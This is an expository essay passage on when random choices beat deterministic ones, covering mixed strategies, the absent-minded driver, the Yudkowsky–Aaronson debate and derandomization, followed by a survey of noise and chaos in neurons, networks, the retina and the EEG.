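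Bob's coin also needs to be unpredictable only to Ann. A pseudo-random generator will do unless she knows the seed or can work out the generator's state. In an early programming contest for rock-paper-scissors, one entry inferred the state of the random number generator and played whatever would beat its next throw. Biologists have since asked whether animals vary their behaviour against opponents for the same reason that Bob does.

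### A robot that cannot tell two rooms apart

The case for random choice is much weaker when the decision-maker has no opponent. Computer scientists often describe a task as a Markov decision process, in which an agent sees the state of its surroundings, picks an action, receives a payoff and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. Every such process with finitely many states and actions has at least one deterministic policy, or rule for picking actions, that is as good as any other policy, including random ones, for maximizing the agent's total discounted payoff.

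This holds even if the environment is highly random. Suppose that in some state one action is worth 10, including all its later consequences, and another is worth 6. An agent that picks the better action with probability *r* gets 10*r* + 6(1 − *r*) on average, which is never more than 10 because an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

The theorem assumes that the agent can see what state it is in. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, gave an example with two hidden states in which its conclusion fails. In a robot version of the example, the robot moves left or right between two identical-looking rooms that are side by side. It earns 1 for changing rooms and loses 1 for hitting a wall, which leaves it where it was. Engineers call it state aliasing when two states that require different actions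 produce the same sensor reading.

A memoryless robot with a fixed rule must do the same thing every time, since everything it sees is the same. If it always goes left, it earns 1 at most once and then bumps into the wall forever. If it tosses a fair coin at each step, it breaks even on average from either room. Suppose each payoff counts for 0.9 as much as it would have one step earlier. The totals are then:

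| How the robot chooses | Total discounted payoff |
|---|---|
| Always left (best case) | −8 |
| Fair coin at each step | 0 on average |
| Left and right in turn (worst case) | 8 |
| Sees which room it is in | 10 |

The coin beats any fixed response to the sensor reading. But a robot that alternates beats the coin by a wide margin, because it bumps into a wall at most once and then earns 1 at every step. It needs only one bit of memory, to record which way it went last. Singh and colleagues still recommended searching among random policies, arguing that methods for working out the hidden state need a lot of computing and data, and usually assume that the designer knows how many states there are.

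A robot that used pseudo-random numbers would not be memoryless, because the generator has to store its current number. A robot with enough memory for that number could instead store the one bit that would help it more.

### The absent-minded driver

The robot needs a coin because it cannot tell some situations apart. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, studied the same difficulty in a person who makes at most two decisions. A man in a bar plans his drive home along a highway. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he must take the second exit. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he misses both, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

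If he plans to exit, he will turn off at the first intersection and get 0. If he plans to continue, he will end up at the motel and get 1. No fixed plan gets him home. But suppose he continues with probability *p* at each intersection. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, and he reaches the motel if he continues twice, so his average payoff is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

A fair coin gives 1.25. The best value is *p* = 2/3, which gives 4/3.

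The driver must randomize afresh at each intersection. If he tosses a coin once in the bar and follows the result all night, his payoff will be either 0 or 1, so it cannot average more than 1. Piccione and Rubinstein also prove that a lone decision-maker can gain by randomizing on the way only if he is absent-minded, meaning that two points on a single path look the same to him. They credit this result to a 1957 paper by John Isbell. Ordinary forgetting is not enough. Someone who learns a fact on Monday and forgets it by Friday may do badly, but some fixed plan will still work as well for him as any random one.

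The driver became famous, however, because he seems to have a reason to abandon the best plan even though he has learned nothing unexpected and his wishes have not changed. Suppose he adopted that plan, which was to continue with probability 2/3, and now finds himself at an intersection. He always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so he should think it 60 per cent likely that this is the first. If he now reconsiders the probability he will use from here on, the best value is 1/3.

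Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no inconsistency if the driver treats himself as choosing only at the intersection where he is, with his behaviour at the other one fixed at a 2/3 chance of continuing. If he is at the first, continuing leads to an average of 2, because he will then exit for home a third of the time. If he is at the second, continuing gives 1. So continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and exiting is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4, which is also 1.6. He has no reason to prefer either, and may as well follow the plan. Philosophers still disagree about what the puzzle is about, though not about the value of the coin when the driver plans at the bar. Spohn (2025), in *The Puzzle of the Absent-Minded Driver is Not about Absent-Mindedness*, argues that the puzzle comes from alternatives that a person can pick out only as "this one".

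### Two copies that must answer differently

Isbell had in mind an organization whose head office sends the same instructions to many agents who want the same thing but act in different places. In this interpretation, the drivers at the first and second exits are two employees following the same instructions rather than one forgetful person.

cousin_it (2011), in *Attempts to work around Goedel's theorem by using randomness*, reduced the problem to its simplest form in a forum discussion. Someone makes two copies of you and asks each for a 0 or a 1. If the answers differ, you win a million dollars, and otherwise you get nothing. Any deterministic rule, given the same inputs, produces the same answer twice and loses. If each copy independently answers 1 with probability *p*, the chance of winning is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 1/2. The copies then win half the time.

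Another participant in the discussion, saturn, replied that the coin is an input under another name. A randomized rule is a deterministic rule plus a source of random digits, and by convention nobody counts those digits as input. Two copies that toss separate coins have therefore received different information. If so, other differences should do as well, and some should do better:

| What the two copies go by | Chance of winning |
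|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the shared rule | 0 |
| One quantum coin toss, shown to both | 0 |
| Pseudo-random numbers from the same seed | 0 |
| Pseudo-random numbers from separately chosen seeds | About 1/2 |
| A separate quantum coin for each | 1/2 |
| Cards marked "0" and "1", one for each copy | 1 |

A truly random event doesn't help if both copies see it. But if their ordinary printed cards show different digits, the copies win every time by following the simple rule "answer with the digit on your card".

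The driver is in the same position. A third participant, Tyrrell McAllister, described the driver's coin as a channel that delivers a signal at each intersection. In this description, the driver knows only that the signal falls in a certain set one time in three, and he follows the deterministic rule "exit if the signal is in the set". A more useful signal would improve his score. Suppose one exit sign is red and the other blue, and he has no idea which comes first. He can plan to exit at red and continue at blue. Half the time red comes first and he gets 0. Otherwise he gets home and scores 4. He averages 2, compared with 4/3 using the coin and 4 if he knew the order.

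### The combination lock

Computer scientists use random numbers far more widely than these puzzles suggest, for tasks that may involve no rival and no second copy. They shuffle data before sorting it, estimate areas by scattering points at random and start searches from random places. Language models also usually use random numbers to help pick their words.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, argued that such uses are a sign of something wrong elsewhere in the program. In a 2003 mailing-list message, *Re: the virtues of noise*, he had already described the noise that some programmers add when they train neural networks as a low-effort approximation to better methods. His *Worse Than Random* (2008) made the case at length, using the example of a lock that opens to a sequence of four numbers, each from 0 to 19, which gives 160,000 possible combinations.

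A program that repeatedly enters 0-0-0-0 into a lock with 160,000 possible combinations will almost certainly never open it. A program that enters a random combination each time will succeed after 160,000 tries on average. The gain comes from knowing that a combination that has just failed will fail again, not from randomness itself. A programmer who knows this can write a program that goes through the combinations in order, without repeats, and needs about 80,000 tries on average. If the lock changed its combination at random every second, failures would carry no information, and all three programs would do equally well.

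Yudkowsky concluded from this that if a random method beats a deterministic one, the deterministic one must be doing worse than chance at some step, and anyone who can see that should be able to design a deterministic method that beats both. He allowed two exceptions. Randomness can stop an intelligent opponent from exploiting a pattern, and it can save computation when using all one's knowledge would take more effort than it is worth. He also pointed out that programmers who want a better search adjust the probabilities with which the program picks its next step rather than look for a purer source of noise, because a decent pseudo-random generator works as well as thermal noise in a circuit.

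### Two bounds for one algorithm

A day later, in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Yudkowsky addressed a case in which mathematicians seemed to have proved him wrong. The algorithm combines the advice of several experts, who each answer yes or no to a series of questions, such as whether a photograph of a forest has a camouflaged tank in it. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the algorithm adds up the weight behind each answer and gives the answer with more weight. Once the correct answer is known, it halves the weight of every expert who was wrong.

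Let *n* be the number of experts, *m* the number of mistakes the best of them makes, and *M* the number the algorithm makes. Whenever the algorithm errs, at least half the total weight was behind the wrong answer. Halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. So after *M* mistakes the total weight, which began at *n*, is at most *n*(3/4)^*M*. The best expert alone still has a weight of (1/2)^*m*, and the total cannot be less than that. Putting the two together gives

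*M* ≤ 2.41(*m* + log₂ *n*).

In the randomized version, the algorithm says yes with a probability equal to the share of the weight behind yes. If three-quarters of the weight favours yes, it says yes three times in four. Let *F* be the share of weight behind the wrong answer in a given round. The chance of a mistake is then *F*, and the total weight falls by a fraction *F*/2. Mistakes and loss of weight now go together in every round, and this leads to a smaller limit on the average number of mistakes:

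average *M* ≤ 1.39*m* + 2 ln *n*.

If the best of 16 experts makes 10 mistakes, the deterministic algorithm makes at most 33, while the randomized one averages at most 19.4.

This benefit is odd because the algorithm learns the truth about every photograph and adjusts the weights in the same way whatever it answers. Random trials help a learner explore when it must try an action to find out what it does, but random answers give this algorithm no extra information. The computer scientist Avrim Blum, whose proofs Yudkowsky followed, explained that randomness "dilutes the worst case." The deterministic algorithm does worst when slightly more than half the weight is on the wrong answer, because it is then certain to err and the total weight falls by only about a quarter. In the same round, the randomized version has roughly an even chance of being right.

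Yudkowsky replied that the algorithm would reach the deterministic limit only if a bare majority of the weight was wrong every time it erred and every expert was right every time it succeeded, so that it never learned from success. An opponent who knew the current weights and could pick the questions might arrange that. If the random digits are recorded in advance and both the algorithm and the opponent have a copy, the algorithm's answers are as random as before, but the opponent can foresee each one and the better limit no longer holds. The advantage therefore depended on the opponent not being allowed to read the digits.

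He inferred that on ordinary problems the deterministic version should make fewer mistakes. If the answer with 70 per cent of the weight is right 70 per cent of the time, an algorithm that always gives it is right 70 per cent of the time too. One that gives it with probability 0.7 is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time. A reader who simulated experts with independent errors found that the randomized version did do worse on average, and that both versions did far better than their limits. (Another reader pointed out that anyone who tests an algorithm on random data is running a randomized algorithm.)

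A smaller upper limit on mistakes does not prove that an algorithm makes fewer of them. Yudkowsky seems to be right about this algorithm when nobody is choosing the questions to defeat it. It is less clear that his principle covers the other uses of random numbers.

### Aaronson's objection

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, agreed in the comments that randomness never helps on average if the probabilities of the possible inputs are known. A randomized algorithm is equivalent to choosing at random from a set of deterministic ones, and at least one of those must do as well as the average. But he said randomness can help when the aim is to do well on *every* input.

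Aaronson's first example was a string of *n* digits, each 0 or 1, in which either a third or two-thirds are 1s. A deterministic program may need to read 2*n*/3 + 1 digits to find out which. A program that samples at random can be nearly sure after reading a small, fixed number of digits, however long the string is. A reader named Don Geddis objected that this compares certainty with near-certainty, which are different goals. Aaronson then offered a version in which both programs end up certain. Exactly a quarter of the digits are 1s, all in the same half of the string, and the task is to say whether that is the left or the right half.

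A program has the answer as soon as it reads a 1. Whatever fixed order it follows, the 1s may all lie in the places it reads last, and it then needs at least *n*/4 + 1 readings, or 250,001 for a million digits. A program that picks places at random finds a 1 with probability 1/4 at each reading, so it needs four readings on average. The chance that it needs more than forty is about 1 in 100,000. These figures hold for every string that fits the description, even one written by somebody who knew the whole program, as long as the writer could not foresee the random picks.

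Geddis still objected that the random program's four readings are only an average, while the deterministic program is judged by its worst case. A fixed reading order also does well on average if someone shuffles the strings, but that average doesn't help a user who keeps getting the same awkward string. Aaronson's program shuffles its own picks, so it does well on average on each particular string.

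Yudkowsky did not dispute the mathematics, but he suggested that instead of saying "in the worst case", people should say they are assuming the environment is a hostile superintelligence that can read everything in the program except the digits marked "random". Aaronson accepted that theorists do assume something of the sort, and called his field "basically mathematicized paranoia." He added that they do so because they don't presume to know which inputs the world will supply, not because they believe the world is hostile. Yudkowsky replied that once you know your probability distribution, you should use it. Aaronson called that "an enormous 'once'", since a programmer usually has only a vague idea of what people will feed into a program.

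The best argument on Aaronson's side came from other readers, and it doesn't assume that an adversary chooses the inputs. Quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list, picks one item, divides the rest into those that belong before it and those that belong after, and repeats the process on each part. If it always picks the first item, it is fast on most lists but extremely slow on a list that is already in order, because every division leaves one part empty. Sorting a million items then takes about 500 billion comparisons instead of roughly 28 million. Lists that are already in order are common, because people and programs make them. More generally, a short program has a worst input that is easy to describe ("whatever makes this program slowest"), and simple patterns are more common in the world than complicated ones. A fixed rule can therefore do badly on ordinary, regular inputs, and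 a random pick makes that very unlikely.

Yudkowsky could say that a programmer who knows about sorted lists can handle them with a deterministic rule, such as picking the middle item. That works until another common pattern happens to defeat the rule. His principle helps the programmer fix weaknesses she has noticed. A random pick also protects her from those she hasn't, which seems a good reason to randomize even without opponents. But the protection comes from the picks being unrelated to the list, and sorting programs achieve this with pseudo-random generators, which are deterministic.

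### What derandomization proves

Aaronson's strings show that randomness can greatly reduce how much of an input a program must read. Nobody has settled whether it can also greatly reduce the total amount of calculation. Theorists frame this question using two classes of yes-or-no problems, P and BPP. P contains those that a deterministic algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. BPP contains those that an algorithm with a coin can solve in polynomial time with at least a two-thirds chance of being right on each input. Running the algorithm many times and taking the majority answer quickly makes the chance of error tiny.

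Everything in P is also in BPP. Most theorists believe that the two classes are the same, which would mean that flipping coins never saves more than a polynomial amount of time. Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson came closest to proving this in 1997, when they showed that P = BPP if some problem that a computer can solve in exponential time also needs circuits of exponential size. A circuit here is a fixed network of logic gates built for inputs of one length. The assumption is roughly that, for at least one such problem, even custom-built hardware can't greatly reduce the work. It is plausible, but no one knows how to prove it.

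The argument turns difficulty into a substitute for chance.

1. Take a problem that is as hard as the assumption says. From it, build a pseudo-random generator that stretches a very short seed into a long string of digits.
2. Because the problem is hard, no algorithm with a limited running time can tell those digits from real coin tosses by more than a small margin.
3. Run the randomized algorithm once for every possible seed, and take the majority answer.

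The third step is feasible because the seeds are short. A seed of 3 log₂ *n* digits has *n*³ possible values, which is a billion when *n* is 1,000 but still polynomial. The majority answer, which the program finds without using chance, must also be right. If it were wrong for some input, the algorithm would behave differently on that input with the generator's digits than with real coin tosses. It would then distinguish the two, which the second step rules out.

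A much simpler argument proves part of this without any assumption. Suppose that a randomized algorithm errs on each input of *n* binary digits with a probability below 1/2^*n*. There are 2^*n* such inputs, so a random string of coin tosses gives the wrong answer on fewer than one of them on average. Some string must therefore give the wrong answer on none. A programmer who could find that string could write it into the program and would no longer need the coin tosses. Proving that a good deterministic choice exists is easy, but finding it may be very hard. The same gap divided Yudkowsky and Aaronson.

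Finding a deterministic algorithm to replace a random one can take a long time. For decades, the only tests for prime numbers that provably ran in polynomial time on every number used random digits. Three Indian computer scientists found a deterministic one in 2002, but programmers still mostly use the random tests because they are faster. Derandomization therefore supports Yudkowsky's principle in theory, if an assumption holds, but it requires extra computing that he had acknowledged might not be worthwhile.

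### Cheaper opponents, trades and trials

The forum returned to the dispute in 2014, when participants offered cases from outside computer science. One argument was that mixed strategies can help even when the opponent is not a hostile superintelligence. Anyone who keeps losing at rock-paper-scissors to a slightly better player can stop losing, on average, by choosing at random.

In another case, a seller values an object at $800, and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500. The seller would lose by selling it at any price the buyer can pay. But the buyer can pay $450 for a 50 per cent chance of getting the object, decided by a coin toss. On average, the seller gives up $400 of value and the buyer receives $500 of value, so each gains $50 on average. The coin toss substitutes for dividing an object that cannot be cut in half. They could instead bet on any event that both considered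 50 per cent likely, but then they would have to trust each other's account of what they believed, which is unnecessary with a public coin toss.

Medical trials use chance in a similar way. If doctors decide who gets a new drug, they may give it to the patients most likely to recover anyway. Tossing a coin instead breaks the link between treatment and a patient's chance of recovery, including links through factors nobody has thought of. An investigator who knew everything that affects recovery could divide the patients better by design, but she would have little need for the trial. As with quicksort, the random choice is useful because it is unrelated to the cases it is applied to.

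Another argument for Aaronson's habit of planning for the worst came from engineering, and it did not depend on paranoia. Programmers build large systems from parts that they reuse in unforeseen places. If a part works well only when its inputs follow certain probabilities, every part that feeds it has to produce inputs with those probabilities, and no one can check this by looking at a single input. Parts that work on every input avoid this problem.

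### Whether any case needs physical chance

The cases differ in what the coin supplies, and so in what could take its place.

| Case | What the coin supplies | What would do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | Choices that the opponent cannot foresee | Pseudo-random numbers from a secret seed |
| Aaronson's strings, quicksort, medical trials | Choices unrelated to the input or the patients | Pseudo-random numbers from an unrelated seed |
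| Robot in two rooms | Different actions on different visits | One bit of memory |
| Absent-minded driver | A chance of different actions at the two exits | Any visible difference between the exits |
| Two copies | A chance of different answers | A different card for each copy |

The substitutes all work in a deterministic world, where the past fixes the seed, the memory and the cards. Only two extreme cases would require physical chance.

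In a deterministic world, an opponent like Laplace's all-knowing intelligence could foresee every toss of Ann's coin and would know any secret seed she used. Against such an opponent, she could secure her average of zero only if some events were truly undetermined. Physicists have come close to certifying randomness of this kind. Aaronson's *Randomness Rules in Quantum Mechanics* describes protocols that use measurements on separated quantum particles to stretch a short random seed into a longer string. The new digits are sure to be random unless faster-than-light communication biased them. The protocols do not refute determinism, because Bohm's deterministic theory includes instantaneous influences between distant particles, although nobody can use them to send messages. But the protocols do rule out any ordinary eavesdropper, which is all that a player or a cryptographer needs.

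The other extreme case is a pair of copies that are identical down to the last particle, in identical rooms, with identical inputs. If the laws of physics are deterministic and work the same way in both rooms, the copies will give the same answer however long they think. Independent chance events would separate them, but chaos would not, since it can only enlarge a difference that already exists. Actual copies of a program run on different machines at different addresses, and a programmer can use the address as the card.

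Even the perfect copies, who never win, have influence. Suppose both answer 0. If either had answered 1 while the other's answer stayed the same, they would have won the million dollars, so each copy's influence on the outcome is 1. They lose because they have no way to make their answers differ. If each flipped a coin, their answers would differ half the time.

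## Noise and chaos in nervous systems: evidence since 1952

Brain cells are full of small molecular events that appear random, and neuroscientists have measured many of them since the 1950s. It is harder to find out whether these events ever change what an animal does, and whether any of them is physically undetermined rather than just hard to predict.

### Synapses and ion channels

A nerve cell, or neuron, keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. When the voltage passes a threshold, the cell fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along a fibre called the axon to synapses, the junctions with other cells. There the spike may cause a packet called a vesicle to release about 2,000 molecules of a chemical transmitter, which change the next cell's voltage.

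A vesicle often stays shut when a spike arrives. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* reports that a spike releases transmitter with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 at synapses in the brain, and experiments on living animals suggest the low end of that range. For one type of connection in rat cortex, *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) gives a probability of about 50 per cent in slices of tissue and 10 per cent in the living animal. If ten spikes arrive together at synapses that each release half the time, five release transmitter on average, but about one time in nine the number is below three or above seven. Vesicles also sometimes open when no spike has arrived.

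Ion channels are a second source of noise. These membrane proteins let charged atoms through when they open, and heat makes them open and close at irregular moments. A thick axon has so many channels that the irregularities average out. In an axon thinner than about 0.3 micrometres, a single channel that opens without any input can set off a spike. Below about 0.1 micrometres, these spontaneous spikes would be so frequent that the axon could not carry a message, and the thinnest axons in any species are about that size.

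Brains reduce noise by averaging. If 100 synapses carry the same signal with independent noise, their combined signal is 100 times that of one synapse but their combined noise is only 10 times as large, because independent noise grows with the square root of the number of synapses. A connection between two cells often has several synapses. If it has five that each release transmitter independently half the time, all five fail for only one spike in 32. In slices of rat cortex, one well-studied type of connection failed for about 5 per cent of spikes.

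Some of the variability in recordings has causes other than this noise. Neurons respond differently when an experimenter repeats the same picture or sound, but the animal's eyes may have moved, or its attention or alertness may have changed. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* describes the view that such hidden states account for much of the variation. In alert monkeys, for example, activity in the visual cortex varied less from trial to trial when experimenters minimized the tiny movements that eyes make while looking at a fixed point. The molecular noise at synapses is real, but it could still be deterministic, like a coin toss.

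### The Hodgkin–Huxley equations

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the spike, which they had worked out from the giant axon of the squid. This axon can be up to a millimetre thick. The main equation is

*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *g*_Na *m*³*h*(*V* − *E*_Na) − *g*_K *n*⁴(*V* − *E*_K) − *g*_L(*V* − *E*_L).

Here *V* is the voltage across the membrane, *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and *I* is the current the experimenter injects. The other three terms are the currents carried by sodium, potassium and a steady leak. Each *g* is a maximum conductance, and each *E* is the voltage at which the corresponding current would stop. The variables *m*, *h* and *n* lie between 0 and 1 and give the state of the channels' gates. Each follows its own equation and moves towards a level that depends on *V*.

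A small rise in the voltage *V* increases *m*, which lets in sodium. The sodium raises *V* further, so the voltage rises rapidly. More slowly, *h* falls and shuts off the sodium while *n* rises and lets potassium out, so the voltage drops again.

The Hodgkin–Huxley equations contain no randomness. The squid's axon has so many channels that Hodgkin and Huxley could use a smooth average instead of modelling each channel's opening. But a smooth system that runs in continuous time can be chaotic if it has at least three variables, and this one has four. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson report in *Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023) that the equations can settle to a steady value, repeat regularly or behave chaotically, depending on the conditions. Experiments on axons showed similar behaviour, although some of the electrical and chemical stimuli were far from anything that occurs in a living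 squid. A neuron in the spiny lobster normally operates closer to the boundary between regular and chaotic behaviour, and its bursts can switch from one to the other.

### The same cell, reliable and unreliable

In 1995, Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski tested how much noise a cortical neuron adds when it turns an input into spikes. They injected the same current into a cell repeatedly. When the current was constant, the first spikes came at nearly the same time on every trial, but the timing of later spikes varied increasingly between trials. When the current fluctuated, spike times matched across trials to within about a millisecond. *Neural variability, or lack thereof* adds that deterministic models can accurately predict a neuron's response to a fluctuating current, despite the noise in its ion channels.

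The difference depends on how steeply the voltage is rising when it reaches the threshold:

timing error ≈ voltage noise ÷ speed of rise.

Suppose the noise is half a millivolt. Under a constant current, the voltage might rise by 0.1 millivolts per millisecond, which makes the spike about 5 milliseconds early or late. If a fluctuating current raises the voltage at 5 millivolts per millisecond, the error is only 0.1 milliseconds. Under a constant current, each late spike also delays the next one, so the errors build up. Under a fluctuating current, the next steep rise comes at the same time even if the last spike was late, so the error doesn't carry over.

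A neuron's spike mechanism can be close to deterministic in practice. Irregular spiking in a living cortex is therefore more likely to come from the synapses or from the network the cells form.

### Why a large random network turns chaotic

Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers showed in 1988 that a network can produce irregular activity without any noise in its parts. Their model has *N* units, and the activity *x* of unit *i* follows the rule

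d*x*_*i*/d*t* = −*x*_*i* + Σ_*j* *J*_*ij* tanh(*x*_*j*).

The first term makes a unit's activity fade, and the second adds up its input from the other units. The function tanh is close to *x* when *x* is small but levels off at −1 and 1, which limits each unit's output. *J*_*ij* is the strength of the connection from unit *j* to unit *i*. The modeller draws each strength once from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance *g*²/*N*, then keeps it fixed. Only the connection strengths are random, and as *Statistical field theory for neural networks* (2019) points out, the network's dynamics are deterministic.

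Here *g* is the coupling strength. Dividing the variance by *N* keeps each unit's total input about the same size however many units there are. An outline of the argument shows why *g* = 1 is special.

1. If every *x* is zero, the network stays silent. Nudge it slightly. For small *x*, tanh(*x*) is almost equal to *x*, so the rule becomes d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *Jx*, where *J* is the whole table of connection strengths.
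2. The nudge is a mixture of patterns across the units, and each pattern grows or shrinks at its own rate. The rate is λ − 1, where λ measures how strongly the pattern re-excites itself through the connections and the −1 comes from fading. (For an oscillating pattern, λ is a complex number and its real part sets the rate.)
3. In a large random table with variance *g*²/*N*, the values of λ fill a disc of radius *g* around zero. The fastest growth rate is therefore *g* − 1.
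4. If *g* is below 1, every pattern dies away. If *g* is above 1, some patterns grow.
5. The growing patterns cannot grow forever, because tanh limits each unit's output.

With *g* = 1.5, for example, the fastest pattern grows at a rate of 0.5 and doubles in about 1.4 units of time. Growth pulls nearby states apart and the limit on output folds them back into a bounded range, and chaos needs both effects.

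These steps do not prove chaos, because the activity might still settle into another steady state or a repeating cycle. To rule this out, the three physicists treated the summed input to one unit as a fluctuating random signal, which is accurate when very many units contribute. The statistics of that signal must match those of the outputs that the units produce in response to it. According to *Efficient coding with chaotic neural networks* (2024), the only stable solution for the collective activity is chaotic. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) has since derived how fast errors grow or shrink in each direction, and confirmed that the number of directions in which they grow is proportional to *N*.

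Real neurons send spikes rather than smooth signals, but *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) reports that spiking networks can also become chaotic if their synapses are slow compared with the cells' firing. Real brains also receive input. In *Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks* (2016), a fluctuating input suppressed the chaos, which then appeared only at much stronger coupling. Kanaka Rajan, a neuroscientist who has worked on such models, told the neuroscience news site The Transmitter that recordings from several brain areas have since confirmed the effect. She said that circuits reduce their own chaos when an animal attends to even a subtle stimulus.

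### Balanced excitation and inhibition

Cortical neurons fire irregularly even though each one adds up thousands of inputs, which should average out to a steady total. Carl van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky explained the irregularity in 1996 by a balance between excitatory inputs, which push a cell towards firing, and inhibitory inputs, which hold it back.

Suppose a cell needs a push of 20 millivolts to fire and has 1,000 excitatory synapses that each contribute 1 millivolt when active. At any moment, each synapse has a one in ten chance of being active, independently of the others. The total averages 100 millivolts with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so it stays far above the threshold and the cell fires as fast as it can. If the cell also has 1,000 inhibitory synapses that each subtract 1 millivolt and are active just as often, the average falls to zero but the standard deviation rises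 to about 13.4 millivolts. The total then exceeds 20 millivolts about 7 per cent of the time, and the cell fires at irregular moments.

The network reaches this balance by itself, because a rise in excitation across the network also makes the inhibitory cells fire more, which brings excitation back down. The cells in the model follow a fixed threshold rule, so the irregularity comes from the rest of the network. *Structured chaos shapes spike-response noise entropy in balanced neural networks* describes such networks as chaotic and extremely sensitive to their starting state when they run without a stimulus. When a changing signal drives them, their spikes vary less than one might expect.

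### One extra spike

A direct way to look for this sensitivity in an animal is to add a spike and see what follows. London, Roth and colleagues recorded from the part of a living rat's cortex that handles signals from the whiskers, and found that one extra spike in one neuron produced about 28 extra spikes in the cells it connects to (*Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, 2010).

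If each of those 28 spikes produced another 28, there would be 784 at the next step and about 22,000 at the one after. Activity in a healthy cortex does not grow this way, so inhibition must remove about as many spikes as the first one adds. The total can stay the same while which cells fire, and when, changes considerably. London and colleagues calculated that the amplification makes a cell's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts regardless of the stimulus. They concluded that the cortex probably carries information in how often cells fire, because this noise would obscure the precise timing of spikes.

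Nolte and colleagues could separate noise from chaos because they used a simulation, a detailed model of 31,346 neurons in rat cortex. They saved the model's complete state and restarted it twice, with different random seeds for the molecular noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages in the two runs had moved more than halfway to being unrelated. Then they fixed the random numbers, which made the model fully deterministic, and added a single spike to one of two runs. The runs still diverged, though more slowly, and did so even when the change was a current so small that it shifted most spikes by less than a twentieth of a millisecond. When the team played recorded inputs to each cell and cut the feedback between cells, an extra spike caused only a brief disturbance, so the network caused the amplification.

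Results from the same model conflict with London and colleagues' conclusion about timing. When the model received a realistic burst of signals from the thalamus, which relays touch information to the cortex, some cells fired at almost exactly the same moments in every run. The incoming spikes were identical each time, so this result is an upper limit on reliability, but it shows that a circuit can be chaotic and still respond precisely to its input.

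Recent work in awake mice also suggests that a single neuron's activity can affect many others. In the preprint *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2025) used patterned light to add a few spikes to one neuron in the visual cortex. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15 per cent of the other neurons they recorded fired more, and fewer than 1 per cent fired less. Earlier estimates had put the affected share below 1 per cent. Using the other neurons' activity, a computer program correctly identified which of up to ten cells the team had stimulated about 60 per cent of the time.

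A single neuron can influence an animal's behaviour, whatever made the neuron fire. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* cites experiments in which rodents detected the stimulation of one cortical cell, although this took a rapid train of spikes rather than a single spike.

### The flickering retina and the rabbit's nose

Sense organs offer cleaner evidence of chaos because an experimenter can control their input. In 1998 Daniel Crevier and Markus Meister showed periodic flashes to the retinas of salamanders and people. At low rates the response was the same for every flash. At higher rates it alternated, probably because the retina had not fully recovered from one flash when the next arrived. As the rate rose further, the pattern repeated only every four flashes and then stopped repeating.

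Mathematicians call this sequence period doubling. It also occurs when you vary the 4 in the rule from the first section, which replaces *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*). The table shows that rule alongside the frequencies AI Impacts gives for the retina.

| Flashes per second | Response repeats after | Number in place of 4 | Sequence settles into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9 | One flash | 2.8 | One value, 0.64 |
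| 9 to 12 | Two flashes | 3.2 | Two values, 0.51 and 0.80 |
| 12 to 15 | Four flashes | 3.5 | Four values |
| Above 15 | No fixed number | 4 | No repeating pattern |

The two doublings that precede the irregular responses at a high flash rate are good evidence that a deterministic process produces those responses. Without the doublings, the irregular responses could have been noise.

In the 1980s, Walter Freeman and colleagues recorded electrical waves from the olfactory bulbs of rabbits and described the normal activity as chaotic. The olfactory bulb is the part of the brain that first receives signals from the nose. When a rabbit smelled something it had learned to recognize, the waves became periodic, with a different rhythm for each smell. A chaotic system contains many repeating paths that it comes close to but never stays on, and Freeman proposed that a familiar smell holds the bulb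 on one of them. If so, the chaos would store memories that the animal can reach quickly.

### Whether the EEG shows chaos or noise

The rabbit claim relies on recognizing chaos in recordings from many cells at once, which has proved difficult. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the summed activity of millions of neurons through electrodes on the scalp. In the 1980s several groups reported signs of chaos in the EEGs of sleeping people. Others then showed that some kinds of noise produce the same signs.

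A standard way to check an EEG for chaos is to compare it with artificial recordings that have the same mix of frequencies but are otherwise random, and see whether a test for chaos gives different results for the two. Pritchard and colleagues did this in 1995 with people at rest. They found that the EEG was not just filtered noise, but they did not find chaos involving only a few variables.

Chaos with many variables remains possible but would be very hard to detect. To see the shape of a chaotic system's path, a researcher needs enough data to fill the space the path runs through. Dividing each dimension into ten gives 1,000 boxes in three dimensions and 10 billion in ten. At 1,000 readings per second, getting one reading for each of the 10 billion boxes would take almost four months, and the brain's condition would change during that time.

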